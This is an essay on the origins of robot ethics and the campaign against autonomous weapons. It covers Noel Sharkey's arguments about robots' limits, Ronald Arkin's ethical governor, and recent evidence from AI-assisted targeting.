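# Robot ethics, the campaign against autonomous weapons, and the origins of concern about AI

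## The people, the machines and the law, 2004 to 2009

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Between 2004 and 2009, a small number of roboticists, philosophers and peace researchers began to ask what would happen if armed forces built such weapons, and most concluded that states should agree not to build them. Their work developed alongside robot ethics, the study of how people should build and use robots and what they may allow robots to do. In the same years, another small group wrote about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than humans in nearly all intellectual work.

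Writers on superintelligence and critics of military robots both warned of machines acting beyond human control, but they pictured very different machines. The writers on superintelligence feared machines too intelligent for people to restrain, while the critics of military robots mostly feared machines too stupid to tell combatants from civilians, and commanders who would let them decide whom to kill anyway. The two groups may have reached the same worry in different ways, or they may have had separate worries and described them in similar terms. Judging which is true requires knowing who these people were, which machines existed at the time and which laws they thought the machines would break.

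### The people

Noel Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, had worked in psychology, artificial intelligence and robotics for about thirty years, and the British public knew him from television programmes about robots. In an interview collected in Dabringer's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he said that he had no training in ethics and had come to the subject indirectly. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Ubois in a 2007 interview that he had taken Pentagon money since the start of his career and saw nothing wrong with it. He agreed with the others that autonomous weapons were coming, but he opposed the ban they wanted and proposed the ethical governor, software meant to prevent unlawful attacks.

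By the middle of 2007, Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, had published an article called "Killer Robots", and Peter Asaro, a philosopher later at The New School in New York, had given a conference talk on the extent to which a robot war could be just. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund, came from peace research. He had worked on sensors for checking that states keep their disarmament agreements, and then on the military uses of very small machines. He was the only one of the five who had made arms control his profession.

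The other side consisted of writers on the singularity, a predicted point after which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding or control. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, became the main organisation working on how to make such machines safe. Roboticists were more likely to cite Hans Moravec, a fellow roboticist who had written about robots succeeding humanity, or Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who warned in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that new technologies might make humans an endangered species. Arkin's *On the Ethical Quandaries of a Practicing Roboticist* mentions both men in half a sentence before discussing the robots he was building.

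### Plans and numbers

The military was already interested in autonomy in the 1980s. The political scientist Armin Krishnan, another of Dabringer's interviewees, recalled that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to build a robot army in that decade, with very little result. One product of the period was an eight-wheeled self-driving vehicle. According to Singer (2009), in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, the generals would never have accepted it because it looked like a camper van.

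Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Armed military robots* that autonomous weapons had been appearing in the roadmaps of all the US forces since the early 2000s, but that governments had held no international discussion of them. Some of the early targets concerned only unmanned vehicles, which a person may still steer from a distance. In 2000, for example, Senator John Warner put into the Pentagon's budget a requirement that a third of the aircraft for attacks behind enemy lines fly without crews by 2010. A 2005 study by the US Joint Forces Command, subtitled *Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, suggested that autonomous robots would be normal on the battlefield within twenty years. In its flight plan for 2009 to 2047, which Sharkey quotes in *Killing Made Easy*, the US Air Force foresaw a single pilot commanding a swarm of aircraft, and artificial intelligence that could make combat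 decisions "without necessarily requiring human input".

Planners had practical reasons for wanting this. A remotely controlled robot saves no manpower if it needs its own operator, and operators cope badly with more than one. Wilson Quarterly's *Robots at War* (2009), an extract from Singer's book *Wired for War*, reports that performance fell by half on average when one person controlled two drones. An enemy who can jam a robot's radio link can also stop it from firing if it has to wait for permission. Some of these ambitions were never realised. The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which was to give each new brigade 330 unmanned vehicles and only 300 manned ones, was cancelled in 2009.

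The number of American military robots grew, though sources disagree about how much. American forces invaded Iraq in 2003 with no robots on the ground. Singer counted 150 at the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 at the end of 2008. The last figure is uncertain. The Wilson Quarterly extract gives it as the upper end of a projection, while Sharkey (2008), in *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom*, put the number at more than 4,000, and his later chapter gives a range of 6,000 to 12,000. Singer also counted 5,331 American drones in 2008, almost twice the number of manned fighter planes.

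Very few of the ground robots carried weapons. Most searched for roadside bombs and disposed of them, and soldiers were grateful. The first ground robot to kill anyone seems to have been the MARCbot, a $5,000 device like a toy truck. One American unit loaded its MARCbots with anti-personnel mines and sent them down alleys where insurgents might be hiding. In June 2007 the Army sent three purpose-built armed robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq. Singer writes that soldiers used them for patrols and sniping, but Sharkey could find no sign that they ever saw action. He reports that an Army official explained that a gun had moved when it should not have. Both men agree that SWORDS was remote-controlled, and every armed drone of the time also had a human operator.

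So the alarm was about plans much more than about any machine already in the field. Sharkey told Dabringer that when journalists started asking him about military robots, he read every American plan he could get hold of. He knew what robots could and could not do, and was shocked by the push towards machines that would use lethal force by themselves.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" in these documents is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. When a human is *in the loop*, that person must approve each attack. The crews who flew armed Predator drones over Afghanistan and Iraq worked this way, from converted trailers in Nevada about 7,500 miles from the people they were watching.

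When a human is *on the loop*, the machine can act by itself while the human supervises and can stop it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries classified two allied aircraft as Iraqi rockets and shot them down. The crews had a few seconds to react. According to the Wilson Quarterly extract, they had the power to veto the machine's decision but did not use it.

*Out of the loop* means that no human takes part. The wars of that decade offer no clear example, so Singer imagined one. In his example, a robot confirms that the vehicle ahead is a Soviet-made T-80 tank, that it is in an authorised free-fire zone, and that no friendly troops or civilians are within 200 metres. It then fires without asking anyone.

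These boundaries are less clear in practice than on paper. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* was patrolling the Persian Gulf with its Aegis air-defence system in semi-automatic mode, the setting that gave the computer the least autonomy. The system displayed an Iranian airliner with a symbol that made it look like a fighter. Other data available to the crew indicated a civilian aircraft, but according to the Wilson Quarterly extract, none of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew challenged the computer, and they authorised it to fire. All 290 people on the airliner died. Humans formally made the decision, but the case is a good reason to doubt that a rule requiring human approval is worth much when the human has little time and trusts the machine more than the other evidence.

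### Two legal rules

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict, and two of its rules recur in the argument over robots. *Distinction* is the duty to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. The legal definition of a civilian is not easy to turn into a computer program. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian is anyone who does not belong to any of the listed categories of combatant, and a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

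Humans break the rule too, sometimes without meaning to. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet, out of reach of ground fire, and its pilots bombed a convoy of buses full of refugees that they mistook for Serbian tanks. Singer thinks a drone might have prevented the mistake, because it can fly lower without risking a pilot. This supports the use of unmanned aircraft, but not yet of autonomous ones, since a person watching the drone's video would still have decided whether to bomb.

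*Proportionality* bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, even when the target is lawful. Sharkey's example, in Dabringer's collection, is a drone strike on a village that was meant to kill an al-Qaeda leader. A newspaper reported senior American officers as saying that they had known of a high risk to children there and had thought the target worth it. Children died, and DNA tests later showed that the leader had not been in the village. Lawfulness depends on what a commander could expect beforehand, so the strike's failure does not settle whether it was lawful. To apply the rule, somebody had to weigh the children's lives against the value of killing one man, and there is no agreed scale for doing so.

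The same protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it, and American military lawyers carry out such reviews. But in 2010 no comprehensive treaty dealt specifically with unmanned systems. Krishnan, who had written a book on the legality of autonomous weapons, saw no serious legal barrier to introducing them. He thought the legality of a particular attack would depend on how and where a force used the weapon.

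### How robot ethics got its name

On 30 and 31 January 2004 the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio chaired the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo, at the villa where Alfred Nobel spent his last years. Veruggio had coined the word "roboethics", in 2002 according to IRI's *Roboethics*, a history of the field by a robotics institute in Barcelona. The sessions dealt with humanoids, robots that help people and the problems of living alongside robots, and none of the session titles mentioned weapons.

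About a hundred experts came, according to Scuola di Robotica's *Anteprima di Ciao Robot* (2007). The organisers' closing statement, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), names only a few of them: Hirochika Inoue, a pioneer of Japanese humanoid robots; Kazuo Tanie and Henrik Christensen, who headed large robotics associations; and Ronald Arkin, who was in the American delegation. Arkin remembered that people from the Vatican and from Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament movement, also came, and he told Ubois that the invitation was part of a "tipping point" in his thinking. The statement does not mention Sharkey, Sparrow, Asaro or Altmann. Because the list is so short, their absence from it proves little, but it fits their own account that they came together in 2009 after reading one another's papers.

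Veruggio and Operto (2010), in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, insist that roboethics is an ethics for the people who design, make and use robots, and has nothing to do with putting an "ethical chip" into the hardware. Arkin, who had been at Sanremo, later designed something rather like such a chip. Veruggio (2005) reports in *The Birth of Roboethics* that the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui found three attitudes among participants in the two days of debate. Some thought their work was purely technical and ethics was not their concern, some asked short-term questions about good and bad uses, and some asked long-term questions, such as how to address the gap between rich and poor countries. Her scheme does not include machines that outgrow their makers, although Veruggio's paper begins with Joy's warning and a similar one from the physicist and Nobel laureate Joseph Rotblat.

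Arkin did much to bring the subject of war into the discussion soon afterwards. He sat on the roboethics committee set up in 2004 by the robotics society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. The committee's founding declaration listed the unintended use of robotics research in warfare among its concerns. Arkin also knew that scientists had clashed over military work before. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had refused defence money and criticised colleagues who took it. Arkin told Ubois that he admired Wiener's stand but thought his confrontational manner had set cybernetics back, and he preferred to work with the military.

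The main events up to the founding of the campaigners' own organisation were these:

- **January 2004:** the Sanremo symposium meets.
- **April 2005:** Arkin speaks on robotics and warfare at a roboethics workshop in Barcelona.
- **February and March 2006:** a workshop in Genoa prepares a "roadmap" for roboethics, with contributions from more than fifty scientists and scholars.
- **April 2007:** a roboethics workshop in Rome includes the military uses of robots among its topics.
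- **June 2007:** the US Army sends its first three SWORDS robots to Iraq, and Asaro gives his talk on robot war at a philosophy and computing conference in the Netherlands, where Arkin also presents his work.
- **January 2008:** Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American association, holds a conference on technology and war at Stanford, with Arkin among the speakers.
- **2008:** Sharkey sets out his objections for fellow researchers in the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems*.
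- **2009:** the US Air Force's flight plan describes humans moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop".
- **September 2009:** Altmann, Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield, one of them taking part electronically.

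## Noel Sharkey's argument that robots are too limited to be trusted with killing

Sharkey based his case against autonomous weapons on his own experience of building robots. For about fifteen years he had trained neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to control them. The University of Sheffield's *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an official account of his influence, lists work on how a robot locates itself, avoids obstacles, and adapts its control of an arm after someone has moved its sensors. He was also a judge on *Robot Wars*, a BBC series in which home-made machines fought each other. The university dates his interest in ethics to 2005, and one of his early worries was about robots that look after children. According to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), he learned of the military plans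 early in 2007 and then spent six months reading those of the US Air Force.

In August 2007 Sharkey warned in an opinion piece for the *Guardian* that people were about to hand decisions over human life to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". He used the phrase again in *The grim reality of robots at war* (2008), an article for the newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British association. He imagined a robot shooting a child in a city at war after she pointed her ice cream at it to offer it some. He told *Times Higher Education* that he was worried about people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, not about super-intelligent robots taking over the world.

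### Three things a robot lacks

Some weapons of the time could already choose targets in a weak sense. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal. It compares the signal with a database and, if the radar is not friendly, dives into the radar. It cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

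Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, had made the same point about the BLU-108, an American munition that descends by parachute and releases four warheads that target hot objects such as vehicles. Over a town, they would destroy buses and cars as readily as tanks. He predicted that robots would discriminate no better than this for the next twenty-five years. They would also be more dangerous, because a BLU-108 can reach only about 820 feet in any direction, while a robot can travel until its fuel runs out.

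The 2012 article names three things a robot would need to respect the duty of distinction, one of which is adequate senses. Sharkey thought that a robot's cameras, infrared and temperature sensors, sonar and lasers might detect a human being but could reveal little else. They could not show that a fighter was wounded or trying to surrender. Laboratory programs could recognise faces in still pictures, but he doubted that they would work on moving people in the confusion of battle, since British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. According to Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots*, computers in 2008 could not even pick out a cow in a barnyard scene.

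Better sensors would not have satisfied Sharkey, because a programmer would still have to tell the machine what to look for. He compares a program to a knitting pattern, in that a computer can carry out any procedure if someone writes down every element in enough detail. In *Killing Made Easy*, he imagines the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot", which would work perfectly if the programmer could also define "civilian" precisely. But the 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the definition to common sense, and a programmer could not turn the 1977 protocol's negative definition into code.

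The third thing robots lack is common sense about the battlefield. Insurgents seldom wear uniforms, so a soldier has to judge what people intend and what they are likely to do next. Sharkey mentions children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. A robot might correctly identify the rifle, or the enemy fighters, and still be wrong to fire. The burial is an odd example, though, because the law may well permit an attack on fighters at a funeral. Sharkey seems to want robots there to act decently as well as obey the law.

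John Canning, a naval engineer, proposed avoiding these problems by letting machines attack only other machines and leaving humans to target people. Sharkey answered that a robot can rarely hit a weapon without hitting the person holding it, and that it may be unable to tell a weapon from a harmless object, such as the girl's ice cream in his example. An enemy could also trick the robot into attacking a hospital by putting weapons on its roof.

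Sharkey thought that machines might achieve some limited visual discrimination in narrowly constrained circumstances within fifty years. But he suspected that discrimination at a human level, with common sense and awareness of the battlefield, was computationally intractable, meaning that no realistic amount of computing would achieve it. In a footnote, he conceded that, as a scientist, he could not exclude a "black swan" event that would change his mind. His conclusion was more modest. Since nobody had evidence that machines would ever apply the principle of distinction as well as human soldiers, nobody was entitled to rely on their doing so when civilian lives were at stake. A surprising laboratory result would not defeat that argument until somebody had shown that the machine also worked in war.

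Sharkey's argument is strongest for wars against insurgents, and he thought the whole point of robot weapons was to help in such wars. But he admitted in 2009 that if all combatants wore clearly marked uniforms, or better still radio tags, robots might raise much the same problems as conventional bombardment. A force that confined robots to a "kill box", an area marked out for attack, could treat them legally as a bombing mission.

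### The easy and the hard proportionality problem

Arkin had argued that robots could calculate proportionality better than humans. Sharkey replied that this was true of only part of the task, the easy proportionality problem of choosing and aiming the weapon that will harm the fewest civilians once somebody has decided to attack. The US military already had software for this, called Bugsplat. If the target were near a school with 200 children in it, the software might find a bomb that would kill 50 of them instead of all 200.

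The hard proportionality problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Bugsplat cannot help with that decision, and fifty dead children may be far too many. To calculate an answer, a machine would need an agreed scale for weighing lives, which the law lacks. It would also have to estimate the military advantage by comparing how the war would probably go with and without the attack. An attack that turns the local population against the attacker may bring no military advantage.

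Sharkey also points to uncertainty about the target. He cites a case from the journalist Seymour Hersh, in which CIA drone operators mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and killed three people, apparently local men looking for scrap metal. During the Vietnam War, South Vietnamese officials put people on an American assassination list to get rid of gambling debts or settle family quarrels. A machine would have to discount a target's value for every unreliable link in the chain of informants.

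But people made all of those mistakes, and commanders have no scale for weighing lives either. Sharkey accepts that they make such decisions almost daily, using what he calls a subjective metric. So the hard proportionality problem doesn't seem to be a shortcoming of robots in particular that better engineering might one day remove. He thinks that where there is no agreed scale, the judgement should belong to an experienced person who can answer for it. That is a claim about accountability, and it would hold even if a robot's judgements were as good as a commander's.

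### Natural magic, soldiers and nannies

Sharkey argued that people would arm machines this limited because they systematically overrate them. In 2006 he and Amanda Sharkey, a colleague at Sheffield, published an article on artificial intelligence and "natural magic", the art of trick and illusion that the old builders of automata thought they were practising. Futurismic's *The dangerous dream of artificial intelligence* (2009) quotes an interview in which he traced this art back to Hero of Alexandria, who built a programmable robot in AD 60. People tend to attribute feelings and intentions to objects that move like animals, and puppeteers have exploited this since ancient times.

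Soldiers, too, sometimes treat robots as if they were alive. In the mid-1990s the roboticist Mark Tilden tested a many-legged mine-clearing robot in Arizona. It stamped on each mine it found, losing a leg each time, until a colonel watching the test stopped it because he felt it was inhumane. Some soldiers in Iraq took their bomb-disposal robots fishing and put a rod in the gripper.

Such illusions are mostly harmless in a laboratory or on a fishing trip, but Sharkey thought they were dangerous in a debate about who may kill. A Pentagon official, Gordon Johnson, had told the *New York Times* that robots do not get hungry, are not afraid and do not forget their orders. Sharkey remarked that the same is true of a landmine and of his washing machine. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, had complained that researchers mislead themselves with "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND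 that programmers give to parts of their programs. He suggested calling the part G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. Sharkey made the same complaint about the vocabulary of Arkin's ethical governor.

Sharkey feared that the military would use public relations to promise that robots would soon be able to pick out lawful targets, and that this promise would quiet political opposition to using the robots it already had. A false belief about robots could therefore lead to deaths even if the robots never improved. Dennis Gormley, a specialist in missile systems, thought armed forces were less eager to adopt such technology. He told Scientific American that worries about robots running amok ignored how the military makes decisions, and that Air Force officials tended to be slow to adopt technology that might make their pilots look obsolete.

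Sharkey applied the same idea to robot carers. *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (Sharkey, 2008), a two-page article in *Science*, discussed both child-minding robots and robot weapons. Japanese and South Korean companies had developed robots that could play games with children, recognise their faces and raise an alarm if they wandered off. In trials, most children preferred a robot to a teddy bear. Nobody knew what would happen to an infant left almost entirely to such a machine, and nobody could run the experiment. But infant monkeys that could attach only to inanimate substitutes for a mother had developed severe social problems.

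Two years later, *The crying shame of robot nannies*, by Sharkey and Sharkey, gathered more evidence of how readily children fall for the illusion. In one study, preschool children given a robot dog and a stuffed dog described the two in very similar terms, but in 2,360 interactions they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and the robot 39 times. The paper considers what robots might do within five to fifteen years and expressly avoids the subject of "super smart machines". A robot allowed to stop a child from running into traffic must first classify what she is doing as dangerous, and the Sharkeys imagine one that takes away her doughnuts to prevent obesity. This again means trusting a machine to classify a human situation. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson accepted many of their points but warned, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, that exaggerating a threat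 is no more helpful than trivialising it.

### The three lacks in 2026

Sharkey's claim about the senses has held up worst. Thirty-six of his fifty years remain, and general-purpose AI models not designed for war are already far beyond the example of the cow in the barnyard. They interpret charts and do well on college-level problems, as *HumanSightBench* (2026) notes.

The same models still fail at things that people do easily. *HumanSightBench* tested current models on 2,876 short questions about visual tasks such as counting, reading text and tracking objects, and found consistent weaknesses. Weaknesses on easy tasks matter a good deal for a weapon, because an enemy would look for the scenes that it gets wrong. The test cannot predict how often a weapon would err in battle, where the computer may be smaller, the view worse and the enemy trying to deceive it.

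Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks of intuitive visual reasoning. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80 per cent of those models failed for the same reason. If that holds for weapons, a whole fleet of robots could make the same mistake at once, and a check by a rival company's model might not catch it. Sharkey's 2012 remark that a machine can go wrong in a way that no human ever would has held up better than his doubts about cameras.

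His premise about the definition of a civilian was already weak in 2012, because it assumes that somebody has to write the rule down. A neural network can learn a category from examples, as it does when it learns to recognize cows without a precise definition of a cow. Sharkey knew that neural networks could learn this way, since he had shown in 1998 that a robot navigated better when a neural network learned from its hardwired controllers than when the robot used those controllers alone. Today's language models can also work with vague verbal instructions, so a programmer could give one the text of the protocol.

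To train or test a machine to identify civilians, people have to agree on who in the examples is a civilian. It is easy to agree on which animals are cows, but in an insurgency people often disagree about who is a civilian. A machine could learn to reproduce one army's judgments very accurately, including its prejudices.

Sharkey seems to have been wrong about whether perception or common sense would be harder for machines. He expected some visual discrimination within fifty years but suspected that common-sense reasoning might never come. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* attributes 53 per cent of models' failures to perception and only 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. It attributes another 41 per cent to latent inference, which means working out facts that a picture implies but doesn't show, and the causes of failure include misreading people's intentions. This kind of inference is close to what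 Sharkey meant by awareness of the battlefield, so the children with empty rifles may still be a hard case. The percentages measure why models fail rather than how often, but they don't support the idea that the problem is intractable.

The hard proportionality problem has barely changed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a test in which language models choose targets in simulated conflicts. The test counts how often a model selects a purely civilian target, and treats any number above zero as an apparent breach of distinction. It also counts attacks on dual-use infrastructure, which serves both civilians and armed forces. A high count of these attacks does not by itself indicate illegality, because someone would still have to assess each one for proportionality. Thirteen years after Sharkey's article, researchers could score a machine on distinction, at least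 in a simulation, but this test has no comparable score for proportionality, the judgement he called hard.

### Evidence from AI-assisted targeting

The evidence from real wars mostly concerns software that helps people choose targets, rather than autonomous weapons. AFP's *'Killer robots' talks in battle against the clock* (2026) reports that armies hope this software will let them strike faster and more accurately. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, in Somalia. Civilian harm increased when the programme was introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This does not prove that the software caused the increase, since a campaign's intensity and rules can change at the same time. But it counts against the promise of more humane warfare, which Sharkey had distrusted from the start.

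The worst case so far resembles his example of the school roof. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. Despite its headline, it lists overreliance on AI as only one of the causes, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, and AI's role remains unresolved.

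If these reports are right, Minab is poor evidence for Sharkey's three lacks. The mistake came from old information that the system and the people using it relied on, not from a robot failing to recognise a school. A weapon able to examine the site might even have noticed the mistake. The reports fit his warning about overrated machines much better, because people had come to rely on software for work that had once taken human analysts hours. They also suggest, as the *Vincennes* case had in 1988, that a human decision at the end of the process gives little protection when nobody checks the earlier steps. US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

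### How long a ban

An argument based on robots' limitations supports a ban only while those limitations last, and Sharkey's early proposals were conditional in this way. In 2008, according to Scientific American, he wanted a global ban on autonomous weapons until they could comply with the laws of war. In 2009 he called for states to ban or severely restrict their deployment until international discussions had been held on how they might pass an "innocents discrimination test". By 2012 he wanted a total ban on developing them.

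The three shortcomings cannot justify that last step by themselves, and they support it even less now that machines see and reason far better than Sharkey expected. If a robot passed his test, the earlier proposals would let armies use it. Sharkey may have sensed this difficulty, because he wrote in another footnote to the 2012 article that he was uncomfortable with automated killing for a number of other reasons, which he did not have space to cover.

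## Ronald Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin set out to design an armed robot that would obey the law of war, which Sharkey argued such robots would break. The US Army Research Office funded the three-year project, which began in 2006. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin 2009), his final report to the Army, lists a small staff: a tenth of Arkin's own time, half the time of three graduate students, and part of an undergraduate's. Their tasks were to survey opinion on robots that kill and to give a robot what Arkin called an artificial "conscience", which would keep its actions within the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may fire.

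Arkin assumed that wars would continue and that armies would use autonomous weapons in them, so he asked whether such weapons could obey the law better than soldiers do, rather than campaigning for a ban. In November 2008 he told the *New York Times* his hypothesis that they could, and he defended it in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He thought robots only had to behave better than people, which he considered a low standard, and he never claimed they would behave perfectly.

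### The human baseline

Arkin's main evidence about how people behave in war was a 2006 report by the Army Surgeon General's Office on the mental health and battlefield ethics of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. He reproduces its findings in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). About 10 per cent of the troops said that they had mistreated non-combatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought that they should treat all of them as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent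 person.

Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants, and losing a team member was associated with more violations. Arkin concluded that it was unrealistic to expect normal human beings to obey the law in the horror of battle, even after training.

These numbers are troubling, but they measure soldiers' attitudes and admitted misconduct. They don't measure how often soldiers unlawfully kill people, which is the rate a robot would have to beat. They also include no data on robots, so Arkin had to base that half of the comparison on what he expected machines to become.

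Arkin expected robots to have several advantages over human soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure and risk destruction to get a better look. It feels no anger or fear. It could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and combine reports from many sources faster than any officer. It could also record what the soldiers working beside it did, and they might behave better knowing this. A robot also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin's example is the crew of the *Vincennes*, but the case supports him less than it seems to, because the ship's computer had contributed to their mistake.

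The advantage Arkin put first, that robots don't need to defend themselves, doesn't require autonomy either. A drone operator in Nevada is in no danger from the people on the screen. Arkin knew this, and answered that distance creates its own problem, "numbed killing", in which operators lose the sense that their targets are human. But this counts both fear and its absence against people, so it is unclear what kind of human soldier he would have found acceptable.

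Some of his evidence even supports the opposite conclusion. He cites a US Army inquiry from the Second World War which found that only 15 per cent of 400 men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Arkin lists this among the difficulties of turning people into fighters. But it also spared people on the other side, which would no longer happen with a robot that always fires when its orders require it.

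The respondents to the project's own online opinion survey did not share his confidence. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the results are weak evidence of wider public opinion. Even so, 56 per cent found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations. Sixty-six per cent wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 69 per cent thought that robots would make wars easier to start. The hypothesis does not account for this last risk. An army of robots could commit fewer crimes per battle and still kill more civilians if it fought more battles.

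### From perception to action

Arkin had spent his career on robots that run many simple behaviours at once, and the governor builds on that design. A behaviour, written β, turns a stimulus s into a response r. Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of class slides on Arkin's book, gives the simple example of a robot that stops if there is an obstacle and otherwise drives ahead. Each stimulus has two parts, (p, λ), where p is the kind of thing perceived, such as "combatant", and λ is the certainty the robot's perceptual system assigns to it. If λ is below a threshold τ, the behaviour produces no response.

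The robot's action as a whole, ρ, combines the responses of all its behaviours:

ρ = C(G × B(S))

Here S is everything the robot perceives at that moment, B(S) is the list of responses its behaviours give, G is the weight of each response, and C is the function that merges the weighted responses into one action.

Some of these actions are lethal. Arkin divides the lethal ones into those that satisfy every constraint taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, which he calls ethical, and the rest, which he calls unethical. If P-unethical stands for the rest, the aim of the whole design fits on one line:

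for every action ρ that the robot takes, ρ ∉ P-unethical

"Ethical" in this notation means nothing more than "consistent with the list of constraints". The word will cause trouble later.

The governor sits between the controller that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out. Arkin named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. When the controller proposes an unlawful attack, the governor replaces it with a lawful alternative or with the null response, ø, which means doing nothing. It also tells the robot's planner and the human operator which constraint the attack would have violated. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a later overview by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes the governor as largely a "bolt-on component".

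Inside the governor, one process collects evidence and another applies the rules. Each time the controller proposes an action, the first process turns data from the sensors, the mission plan and outside intelligence into plain statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital". The second process compares these statements with the constraints. In the prototype, this second process was a small logic interpreter written in the programming language Lisp.

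A constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation. The ban on attacking cultural property, for example, is coded as TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark. If both statements are true, the robot may not fire. Prohibitions drawn from the law of war are kept in long-term memory, and two people must approve any change to them. Rules for the particular mission are kept in short-term memory.

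### When the robot may fire

Before any of this starts, a human must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need. The governor then lets the robot fire only if:

- the robot is certain enough of its target (λ is at least τ);
- every prohibition is false;
- at least one obligation is true;
- some weapon can do the job without excessive harm to civilians.

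In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) make an unusual demand: permission to attack is not enough, and the mission's orders must require it. The people who write the orders therefore decide what sorts of target the robot will kill, and the robot looks for targets of those sorts. This makes it more cautious than a soldier who may use his discretion, but it also means the robot cannot choose to spare someone once all four conditions hold.

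If the certainty is too low, the robot can try to raise it, for example by moving closer, instead of shooting first. If a target it has already identified has surrendered or is wounded, the program reclassifies the person as a non-combatant and signals friendly forces to take them prisoner.

The last condition has its own procedure. The prototype gave a simulated drone several weapons with made-up properties, three of which appear here.

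| Weapon | Effectiveness against a convoy of 2–4 vehicles | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb (500 lb) | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The program starts with the most effective weapon. It goes through every position from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards those that break a prohibition, and estimates the "carnage" at each of the others, meaning casualties and damaged buildings. It selects the position with the least carnage, then checks whether that much harm is acceptable in a table based on the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. The table allows no collateral damage at 1, a low level at 2, a medium level at 3 and 4, and a high level at 5. If the harm is too great, the program switches to a less effective weapon and searches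 again. If no weapons are left to try, the robot does not fire.

### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

One 2009 demonstration goes through all of these steps. A simulated drone with four Hellfires and two GBU-12s is flying a set route when it finds an enemy convoy inside a kill zone. The convoy has a hospital just to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north, and a parked taxi to its south. The targets on this mission have a military necessity of 2. The researchers had set the drone's controller to attack any enemy it identified, so it proposes an attack.

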